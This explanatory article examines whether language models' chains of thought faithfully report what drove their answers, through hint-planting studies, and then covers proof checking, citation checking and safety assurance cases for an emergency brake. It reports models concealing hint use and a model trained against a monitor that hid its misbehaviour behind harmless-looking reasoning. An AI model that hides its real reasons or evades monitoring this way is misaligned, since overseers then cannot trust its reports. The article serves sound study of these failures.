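### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a chain of thought reflects what influenced a model's answer by adding something to the question that changes the answer, then checking whether the chain mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy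 fell by as much as 36%. The chains never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whichever option the model had picked.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with six kinds of hint on "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length does not show that it is complete.

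Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The test had four steps:

1. Ask each of 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of the chains acknowledge the hint.

One kind of hint only rearranged the options and changed too few answers to be useful. The results for the other five were:

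| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
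| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The last two columns show the results of two methods of judging the same chains. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether a chain depended on the hint. The second accepted any chain with a telltale word or phrase and passed the rest to a panel of three other models. The second method could accept a chain that mentioned the professor only in passing, while Claude Sonnet 4 could reject it, which probably explains much of the gap in the second row.

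The models' scores, as judged by Sonnet, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know which hints and judge were used.

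People who see only the final answer are even less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. The final answers may also omit the hint because they are short, and a keyword search cannot distinguish between these explanations.

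Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) cites an experiment by Walden and Wanner in which models denied relying on hints even when asked directly.

### Omission or falsehood?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer without further checks. They have four criteria for a faithful chain:

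- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the steps.
- The chain includes every important cause.
- The reasoning is sound.

The last of these, procedural correctness, concerns the quality of the argument rather than the accuracy of the report. The original 2025 version required a faithful chain to be procedurally correct. The 2026 version says this is not strictly necessary, because a model may reason badly, and an accurate report of its reasoning would then include the mistake.

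In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model's written reasoning neither shows how it reached its answer nor supports that answer. The model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 cm, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation, and a reader who followed the steps would get a different answer. In another example, researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues think such results are common because a network can reach the same answer by several routes at once, while a chain of thought describes only one.

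Deletion tests have the same weakness here as with images. The model's answer may change because the edited text is unnatural rather than because the line is missing. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists to settle such doubts.

Despite these doubts, many researchers rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that used them. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers made claims that depend on the chains being faithful, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

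Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that omitting a hint may make a chain incomplete without making it unfaithful. In their main experiments, which used three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test, but some of those chains passed other tests. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. In those cases the text influenced the answer, even though it never mentioned the hint.

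They also drew 128 chains per question to find out whether the hint would appear if the model had more attempts. If n chains end in the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k chains includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model and a professor's hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 chains. For hints hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

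This figure can be high even when few chains mention the hint. If only 10 chains in 100 mention it, 16 chains drawn at random from those 100 have an 84% chance of including at least one mention, but a person who reads a single chain has a 90% chance of finding no mention. Zaman and Srivastava's result is therefore better evidence that the model can mention the hint than that a given chain will.

Researchers also found that a hint can affect a model's answer through its chain of thought without being mentioned there. The hint changes what the model writes, and that text changes the answer. The written steps are then a real cause of the answer, but the reader does not know why the model wrote them.

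### When the model needs to write

The hints in most of these studies were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models difficult mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, this time with a hint to each answer. Some hints took several steps to work out. In one, the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. A model that then got the problem right had almost certainly used the hint.

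In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly hid both the steps and the fact that it was using a clue. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains of thought without seeing the clues. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not.

This is good evidence that a model has to write some things down when a task is hard enough. But METR counted a chain as faithful if it either showed the main steps or disclosed the use of a clue. In its illustration, the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The chain passes because it includes the arithmetic, although it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR counted only chains that mentioned the clue as faithful,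 the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, which they often did not use otherwise.

A model can also keep writing reasoning steps long after it has settled on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and others on this "performative" reasoning. The last steps may read like a careful check, but they cannot have affected the answer.

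### Good arguments from unfaithful chains

Someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right can ignore much of this dispute. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found that the model had features for ordinary addition and others that worked like a lookup table for sums of numbers "near 36" and "near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, the model wrote out the method taught in schools: 6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. This explanation is unfaithful to the model's computation because it omits the lookup table, but a reader can still use it to confirm that the sum is 95.

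A model's chain of thought can accurately report what influenced its answer and still be a bad argument for that answer. In Young's study, for example, a model wrote that it had taken its answer, which was wrong, from a stolen answer key.

Comparing a model's answers to two related questions can reveal a bad argument without access to the model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and others in which a model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X. The reasoning for each answer may look convincing on its own, but at least one of the answers is false.

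Having the model write a program can tie the report and the argument together. Young describes a method by Lyu and others in which a language model translates a question into code, and running the code produces the answer, so the code is faithful by construction. The translation can still be wrong. If the model writes a program that adds only the two short sides of the triangle, the answer of 17 cm does come from the program, but the program is a bad argument for it. The method also works only for questions that can be expressed in code.

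### Proofs that a machine has checked

Proof checkers such as Lean offer the strongest support for a written argument. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, whether from a mathematician or a language model, the theorem holds. The guarantee is the same whether the model found the proof by trial and error, copied it or worked backwards from a hint, so a faithful account of the search would not strengthen it.

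People still have to check whether a Lean proof has gaps, which Lean allows but warns about, and whether its author added any axioms. A false axiom can make anything provable, so a reader should have Lean list the axioms the proof depends on.

A harder task is to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car can stop before it reaches an obstacle d metres away. She uses the formula for the stopping distance and writes the condition as

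v² / (2μg) ≤ d

In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, dividing by zero gives zero, so authors don't have to treat that case separately. As a result, Lean will accept a proof that the condition holds at any speed when μ is 0, which describes a road with no friction. A real car on such a road would never stop. The proof contains no error, but the left-hand side no longer represents a stopping distance. The engineer has to add the requirement that μ is greater than zero, and the kernel cannot detect that she left it out.

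A mathematical paper by a language model might include formal proofs of some results and ordinary written proofs of others. The proof checker Lean can verify only the formal ones. Mathematicians have to read the written proofs line by line, and they also have to check that each formal theorem matches the claim it is supposed to represent.

### Premises and citations

Medical and legal answers depend on facts about the world, so no proof checker can settle them. A doctor or lawyer has to check the premises one by one. Suppose a model tells a borrower in October 2026 that their bank must explain a refused loan, and cites Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. The borrower needs to know at least four things:

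- whether the article exists and gives consumers this right
- whether the bank's assessment involved automated processing of personal data
- whether the national law that implements the article applies yet
- whether any other rule changes the result

The citation is real and supports the first point, but it does not show how the bank made its assessment. The third point is false because the national laws apply only from 20 November 2026. The answer could therefore be wrong even though its only citation is accurate.

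Long arguments are especially likely to include a false premise. If an argument needs ten premises, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that legal AI systems should show users evidence both for and against a model's answer. After the model makes a claim, a separate program searches trusted documents for relevant passages, and another component decides whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. Wehnert acknowledges that the search can miss documents and that the second component can misjudge passages. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish how often either happens.

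Checking a citation means confirming that the document exists, because language models sometimes invent references, and that the cited passage supports the claim, including details such as dates and exceptions. Measured citation accuracy depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and attaches one citation to each of eight, and six of these citations support their claims. Then 75% of the citations are accurate, but only 60% of the claims have a supporting citation.

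### Training for solutions that others can check

Developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The reward has to depend on whether the solution is correct as well as whether the checker accepts it, because a model rewarded for acceptance alone may learn to write persuasive mistakes. One safeguard is to train the checker to reject wrong solutions that look right.

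Training of this kind can make a model less accurate, since it no longer aims only for the right answer. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many errors the checkable steps reveal. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, but people cannot follow its solutions and accept them all. A second model writes clearer solutions and is right 80% of the time. A person who would be right in 70% of the cases they take over rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. Together they are right

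0.8 × 0.95 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 90%

of the time. In this invented case, the clearer solutions only just make up for the lost accuracy, and they require more work from the person.

Training a model to write faithful chains of thought is harder still, because checking whether a chain is faithful requires knowing what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and others penalised inconsistent chains during training but had only partial success, because on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused the answer. They also describe an experiment in which Baker and others rewarded a model for chains that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such chains but continued to misbehave.

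Barez and colleagues propose training a checker on pairs of reasoning chains for the same question. One chain contains the steps the model actually used, and the other is a plausible substitute whose steps did not cause the answer. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which is which, at least for the training examples. It is unclear whether the checker would learn to recognise real reasoning or only a difference in style between the two sets.

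## How can explanations serve as safety evidence?

An engineer who wants to put the emergency brake on the road has to show that the whole system is safe enough, which a good explanation of one decision cannot do. Safety engineers show this with an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard's definition of an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument" that a system will work as intended, for a defined use in a defined environment. The engineer breaks each claim into narrower ones until a test result, a proof or an inspection report can directly support each of them.

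### From hazard to evidence

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, the network decides whether the camera shows a pedestrian there. The case starts from two hazards: missing a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal although the driver can still brake, and braking for nothing, which can also be fatal and which the driver can do nothing about.

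Two requirements follow from the hazards. The network must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision in less than four seconds, and it must reject images that do not resemble its training data. These requirements lead to measurable limits. For example, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres.

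The same steps work for the three-input brake. Suppose the main claim is that it is acceptably safe on country roads, by day, at up to 15 metres per second. One hazard is that the car hits a stationary obstacle. The car needs 29 metres to stop on a wet road, and if the detector and brakes take half a second to respond, it first travels another 7.5 metres. The detector must therefore switch x1 on at least 37 metres from the obstacle. The other hazard is braking for a shadow, so a second requirement limits how often x1 comes on when the road is clear. The engineer then needs evidence for several narrower claims:

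| Claim | Evidence | What this evidence cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The brake fires whenever x1 is on and x2 or x3 is on | A formal proof | That the rule is a good one, or that x1 is correct |
| The detector finds obstacles at 37 metres and rarely reports one on a clear road | Tests on images kept out of training | How the detector performs in conditions that the tests left out |
| The detector does not depend on red tail lights | Attributions that suggest what to test, then tests on edited pictures | From attributions alone: that the detector uses a highlighted feature, or that its output is right |
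| The car does not brake because of images unlike the training data | A runtime check that rejects such images | That the detector is right about the images that pass |

SMIRK's runtime check can also prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian. The check uses a second model to recognise unfamiliar images, along with simple rules such as that pedestrians do not fly, and the car does not brake if the check rejects an image. A stricter check therefore reduces unnecessary braking but makes the car fail to brake for real pedestrians more often.

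SMIRK's models produce no explanations of their outputs, yet Borg and colleagues assembled all 34 items that their assurance method calls for. They kept the case manageable by restricting it to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Some of the evidence came from people reading documents, and one such inspection found that the requirements did not cover pedestrians of different sizes and appearances. An attribution could not have revealed this gap, because the gap was in the requirements, not the network.

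### Checking a sign's attributes

A runtime check can also use an explanation. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, tested this on German traffic signs. Their check, attribute-based verification, has four steps:

1. One part of the network names the sign, choosing from 43 classes.
2. Another part lists the sign's attributes, meaning its colours, shape, digits and symbols.
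3. A program finds every class that fits these attributes, using conditions that people wrote.
4. The program accepts the decision if the class from step 1 is the only one that fits. Otherwise it rejects the decision.

The program accepts the network's classification of a sign as an 80 km/h limit if the network also lists a round shape, the colors red and white, an 8 and a 0. If the 8 is missing, the listed features fit no class and the program rejects the classification. It also rejects a classification if the network finds both a bicycle and the symbol for an uneven road, because these belong to different classes.

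Kronenberger and Haselhoff compared several ways of connecting the two parts. Their percentages imply these approximate counts for every 10,000 signs in three of the designs:

| Design | Wrong decisions before the check | Wrong decisions rejected | Correct decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and attributes predicted separately | 766 | 608 | 897 |
| Attributes predicted using the class | 797 | 374 | 641 |
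| Class predicted using the attributes | 196 | 139 | 1,033 |

Most rejections in all three designs were false alarms. The check caught 79% of the errors when the network predicted class and attributes separately, but only 47% when it used the class to predict the attributes, probably because a network that has wrongly chosen "80" then tends to list an 8 and a 0 as well. Kronenberger and Haselhoff had based the attributes on the class so that they would explain the specific decision, but this made the attributes worse at exposing errors.

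In the separate design, the listed attributes do not influence the class, so they do not faithfully explain it. The check works because the attributes are good reasons for calling the sign an 80 limit. But both parts share the same early layers, so a sticker that makes a 3 look like an 8 could fool both.

The third design let through the fewest errors, about 57 in 10,000, mainly because it made fewer to begin with. It also rejected almost 12% of all signs, so a car would need a safe way to proceed without a reading. Kronenberger and Haselhoff do not report whether rejecting the least confident decisions would have worked as well.

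### Checking attributions against physics

Optical networks send data through fibres as light. Before using a new route, called a lightpath, the operator needs to know whether the signal will arrive in good enough condition. Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks*, trained a model to predict this and used SHAP to check its decisions before they took effect:

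1. The model gives the probability that the lightpath will work, and approves or refuses it.
2. The system flags the most uncertain decisions, between 0.5% and 5% of the total.
3. It computes SHAP scores for each flagged decision and selects the four largest, ignoring their signs.
4. A coherence check adds these four scores. The sum must be positive for an approval and negative for a refusal.
5. A physics check requires at least one of the four to belong to a core feature, such as the length of the path. An unusually long path must not count in favour of approval, because signals get worse with distance.
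6. If a decision fails either check, the system defers it, for example to a human operator.

Ayoub and colleagues compared this with deferring every flagged decision. They do not report false alarms directly, but their percentages imply roughly the following for every 10,000 decisions in the first of two datasets, with 2% flagged:

| What the system defers | Wrong decisions deferred | Correct decisions deferred |
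|---|---|---|
| Every flagged decision | 41 | 165 |
| Flagged decisions that fail a check | 19 | 36 |

The checks therefore saved operators a lot of work, although about two thirds of the deferred decisions were still correct. They reduced the rate of wrong approvals by 83%, compared with 79% for deferring every flagged decision. The checks only apply to flagged decisions, so they cannot have caught more wrong approvals than deferring all flagged decisions did. The rate fell further with the checks because they left more correct refusals in the total from which Ayoub and colleagues calculated it.

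The checks did not reduce wrong refusals, whereas deferring every flagged decision removed 97% of them. The reason may be that SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose the average probability is 0.9 because most lightpaths work. For an uncertain approval at 0.55, the scores add up to −0.35, so the four largest will usually count against approval and the system will defer the decision. For an uncertain refusal at 0.45, they add up to −0.45, which is consistent with refusing, so the decision usually passes. The coherence check may work mainly by deferring uncertain approvals, which a system could do without SHAP, but Ayoub and colleagues did not test that simpler rule.

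Ayoub and colleagues also did not test whether the SHAP scores were faithful. If a score wrongly shows a long path counting in favour of approval, the system defers a decision that may be fine. If the scores don't show that the model used an irrelevant feature, the system can let a bad decision through. They confirmed the directions in the physics rules using SHAP plots of the model's general behaviour, so the same distortion could affect both the rule and the check. Faithful scores can also cause false alarms, since a sound model may use a feature only to correct another measurement.

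A check based on unfaithful scores can still be useful if the decisions that fail it are wrong more often than those that pass. An assurance case could then cite the measured share of errors that the check catches, but engineers would have to remeasure that share whenever the model or the network changed. The case could not cite a passed check as proof that the model had followed the physics. Ayoub and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept.

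### Writing explanations into the requirements

An engineer who wants to use explanations as safety evidence first has to decide what they are for. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts two projects. One must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons. In the other, no accident is acceptable, so engineers may need to predict the model's behaviour in advance.

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, offer three questions for specifying an explanation:

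- **Source:** Does it come from the process that made the decision, or from a separate procedure that observes the system from outside?
- **Depth:** Does it cover only how the model used its inputs, or also how training produced the model? At the shallower level, a saliency map shows which inputs mattered, while a decision tree also shows how they combined.
- **Scope:** Does it cover particular decisions or the model's general behaviour? (Sheh and Monteath call the first kind "justification", although it need not show that a decision was good.)

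On one view, a plausible account from a separate procedure may be enough when a service robot takes an unexpected route, but an accident investigation needs the true source of the decision and a full explanation of it. If a car's detector ignored an unlit trailer, a record that the detector's signal, x1, was off would explain why the car did not brake. An investigator would also want to know about the tail lights in the detector's training pictures, because they show where else it may fail and how to retrain it.

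Some explanation requirements can be precise enough for software to verify. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) use a formal logic to write them as hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a property of a whole set of possible runs of a system, so testing it means comparing runs. This suits explanations because a person knows something only if it holds in every run that would look the same to them.

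Their example is a hiring system that makes an offer when an applicant's field and gender match the recruiter's preference. One of their requirements is that every applicant who gets no offer knows a specific combination of field and gender that would have earned one. Suppose a woman with a background in IT applies when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. If the system shows her the preference afterwards, she knows that a sales background would have earned her an offer. If the preference stays hidden, the recruiter may, for all she knows, have wanted an accountant, so she can't identify any combination that would have worked.

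Finkbeiner and Siber prove that software can determine whether a system with a finite number of states meets such a requirement. But the requirement covers only what the applicant can learn. If the recruiter wanted a man, the system could meet the requirement by letting the applicant find out that she was rejected because she is a woman.

Regulators also ask for different explanations for different readers. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates what pilots and other users need during operation from what developers, authorities and accident investigators need. The same year, the US, Canadian and UK medical device regulators published joint transparency principles that cover a device's intended use, development and performance. The principles include the device's logic only "when available", so the regulators do not expect every device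 to explain its outputs. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator comes closer to an assurance case because, according to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), it treats an explanation of an AI system as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers argue that nobody needs an explanation from a system that has proved reliable. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) presents their case before replying to it. Alex London points out that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can harm patients. Maya Krishnan argues that developers can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without looking inside the model.

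Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may trust the output of a reliable process, but they require more than a good test score. A system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if its measured accuracy were high, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Their standard therefore still depends on reasons, but people apply them to the whole system before using it.

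Buijsman replies that people can still make poor decisions with an accurate AI system. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. Buijsman accepts that common explanation methods have done little to fix this, and places more hope in explanations designed to make the system's advice easier to check.

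He also argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to correct mistakes. An applicant may accept every fact in a file and still object to what the decision-maker concluded from them. An organisation that doesn't know why a decision went wrong will find it harder to prevent the next mistake.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He recommends giving such systems a role in which people can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. For example, a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can suggest which tests to run, and doctors then base the diagnosis on the results. An insurer can let a system approve claims automatically and have an employee examine every other claim without the system's advice.

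This solution does not work for the emergency brake, because nobody has time to review its decision. Buijsman's point about people misusing advice does not apply either, so the argument for the brake's safety has to rely more on tested reliability. Explanations can still help engineers find faults before the car goes on sale and investigate accidents afterwards.

### How many trials does it take?

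Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that the brake fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below p with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs enough failure-free trials to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

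To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is a single failure. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million failure-free trials.

The trials have to be independent. SMIRK must process at least ten images a second, so 30,000 images could come from 50 minutes of video. But neighbouring images show the same pedestrian in the same light, so a network that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. If errors were independent, a network that misses 7% of pedestrians would miss the same person in five images in a row less than twice in a million attempts. Because errors are not independent, Borg and colleagues set a separate requirement for sequences of five images.

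The trial conditions also have to resemble those in which people will use the brake. Suppose it fails once in 100,000 uses in daylight but once in 100 at dusk. It would have a 74% chance of completing 30,000 daylight trials without a failure. But if 5% of its real use is at dusk, it would fail about once in 2,000 uses overall, five times as often as the manufacturer claims. More daylight trials would not reveal the problem. Retraining also weakens the inference, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

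Engineers often don't know in advance which conditions matter. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. No number of daytime trials would have exposed that mistake. If attributions keep highlighting tail lights, they could help engineers notice that unlit trailers are missing from the tests. A failure to stop behind one would be evidence against the brake's safety, even after 30,000 successful stops behind cars with their lights on.
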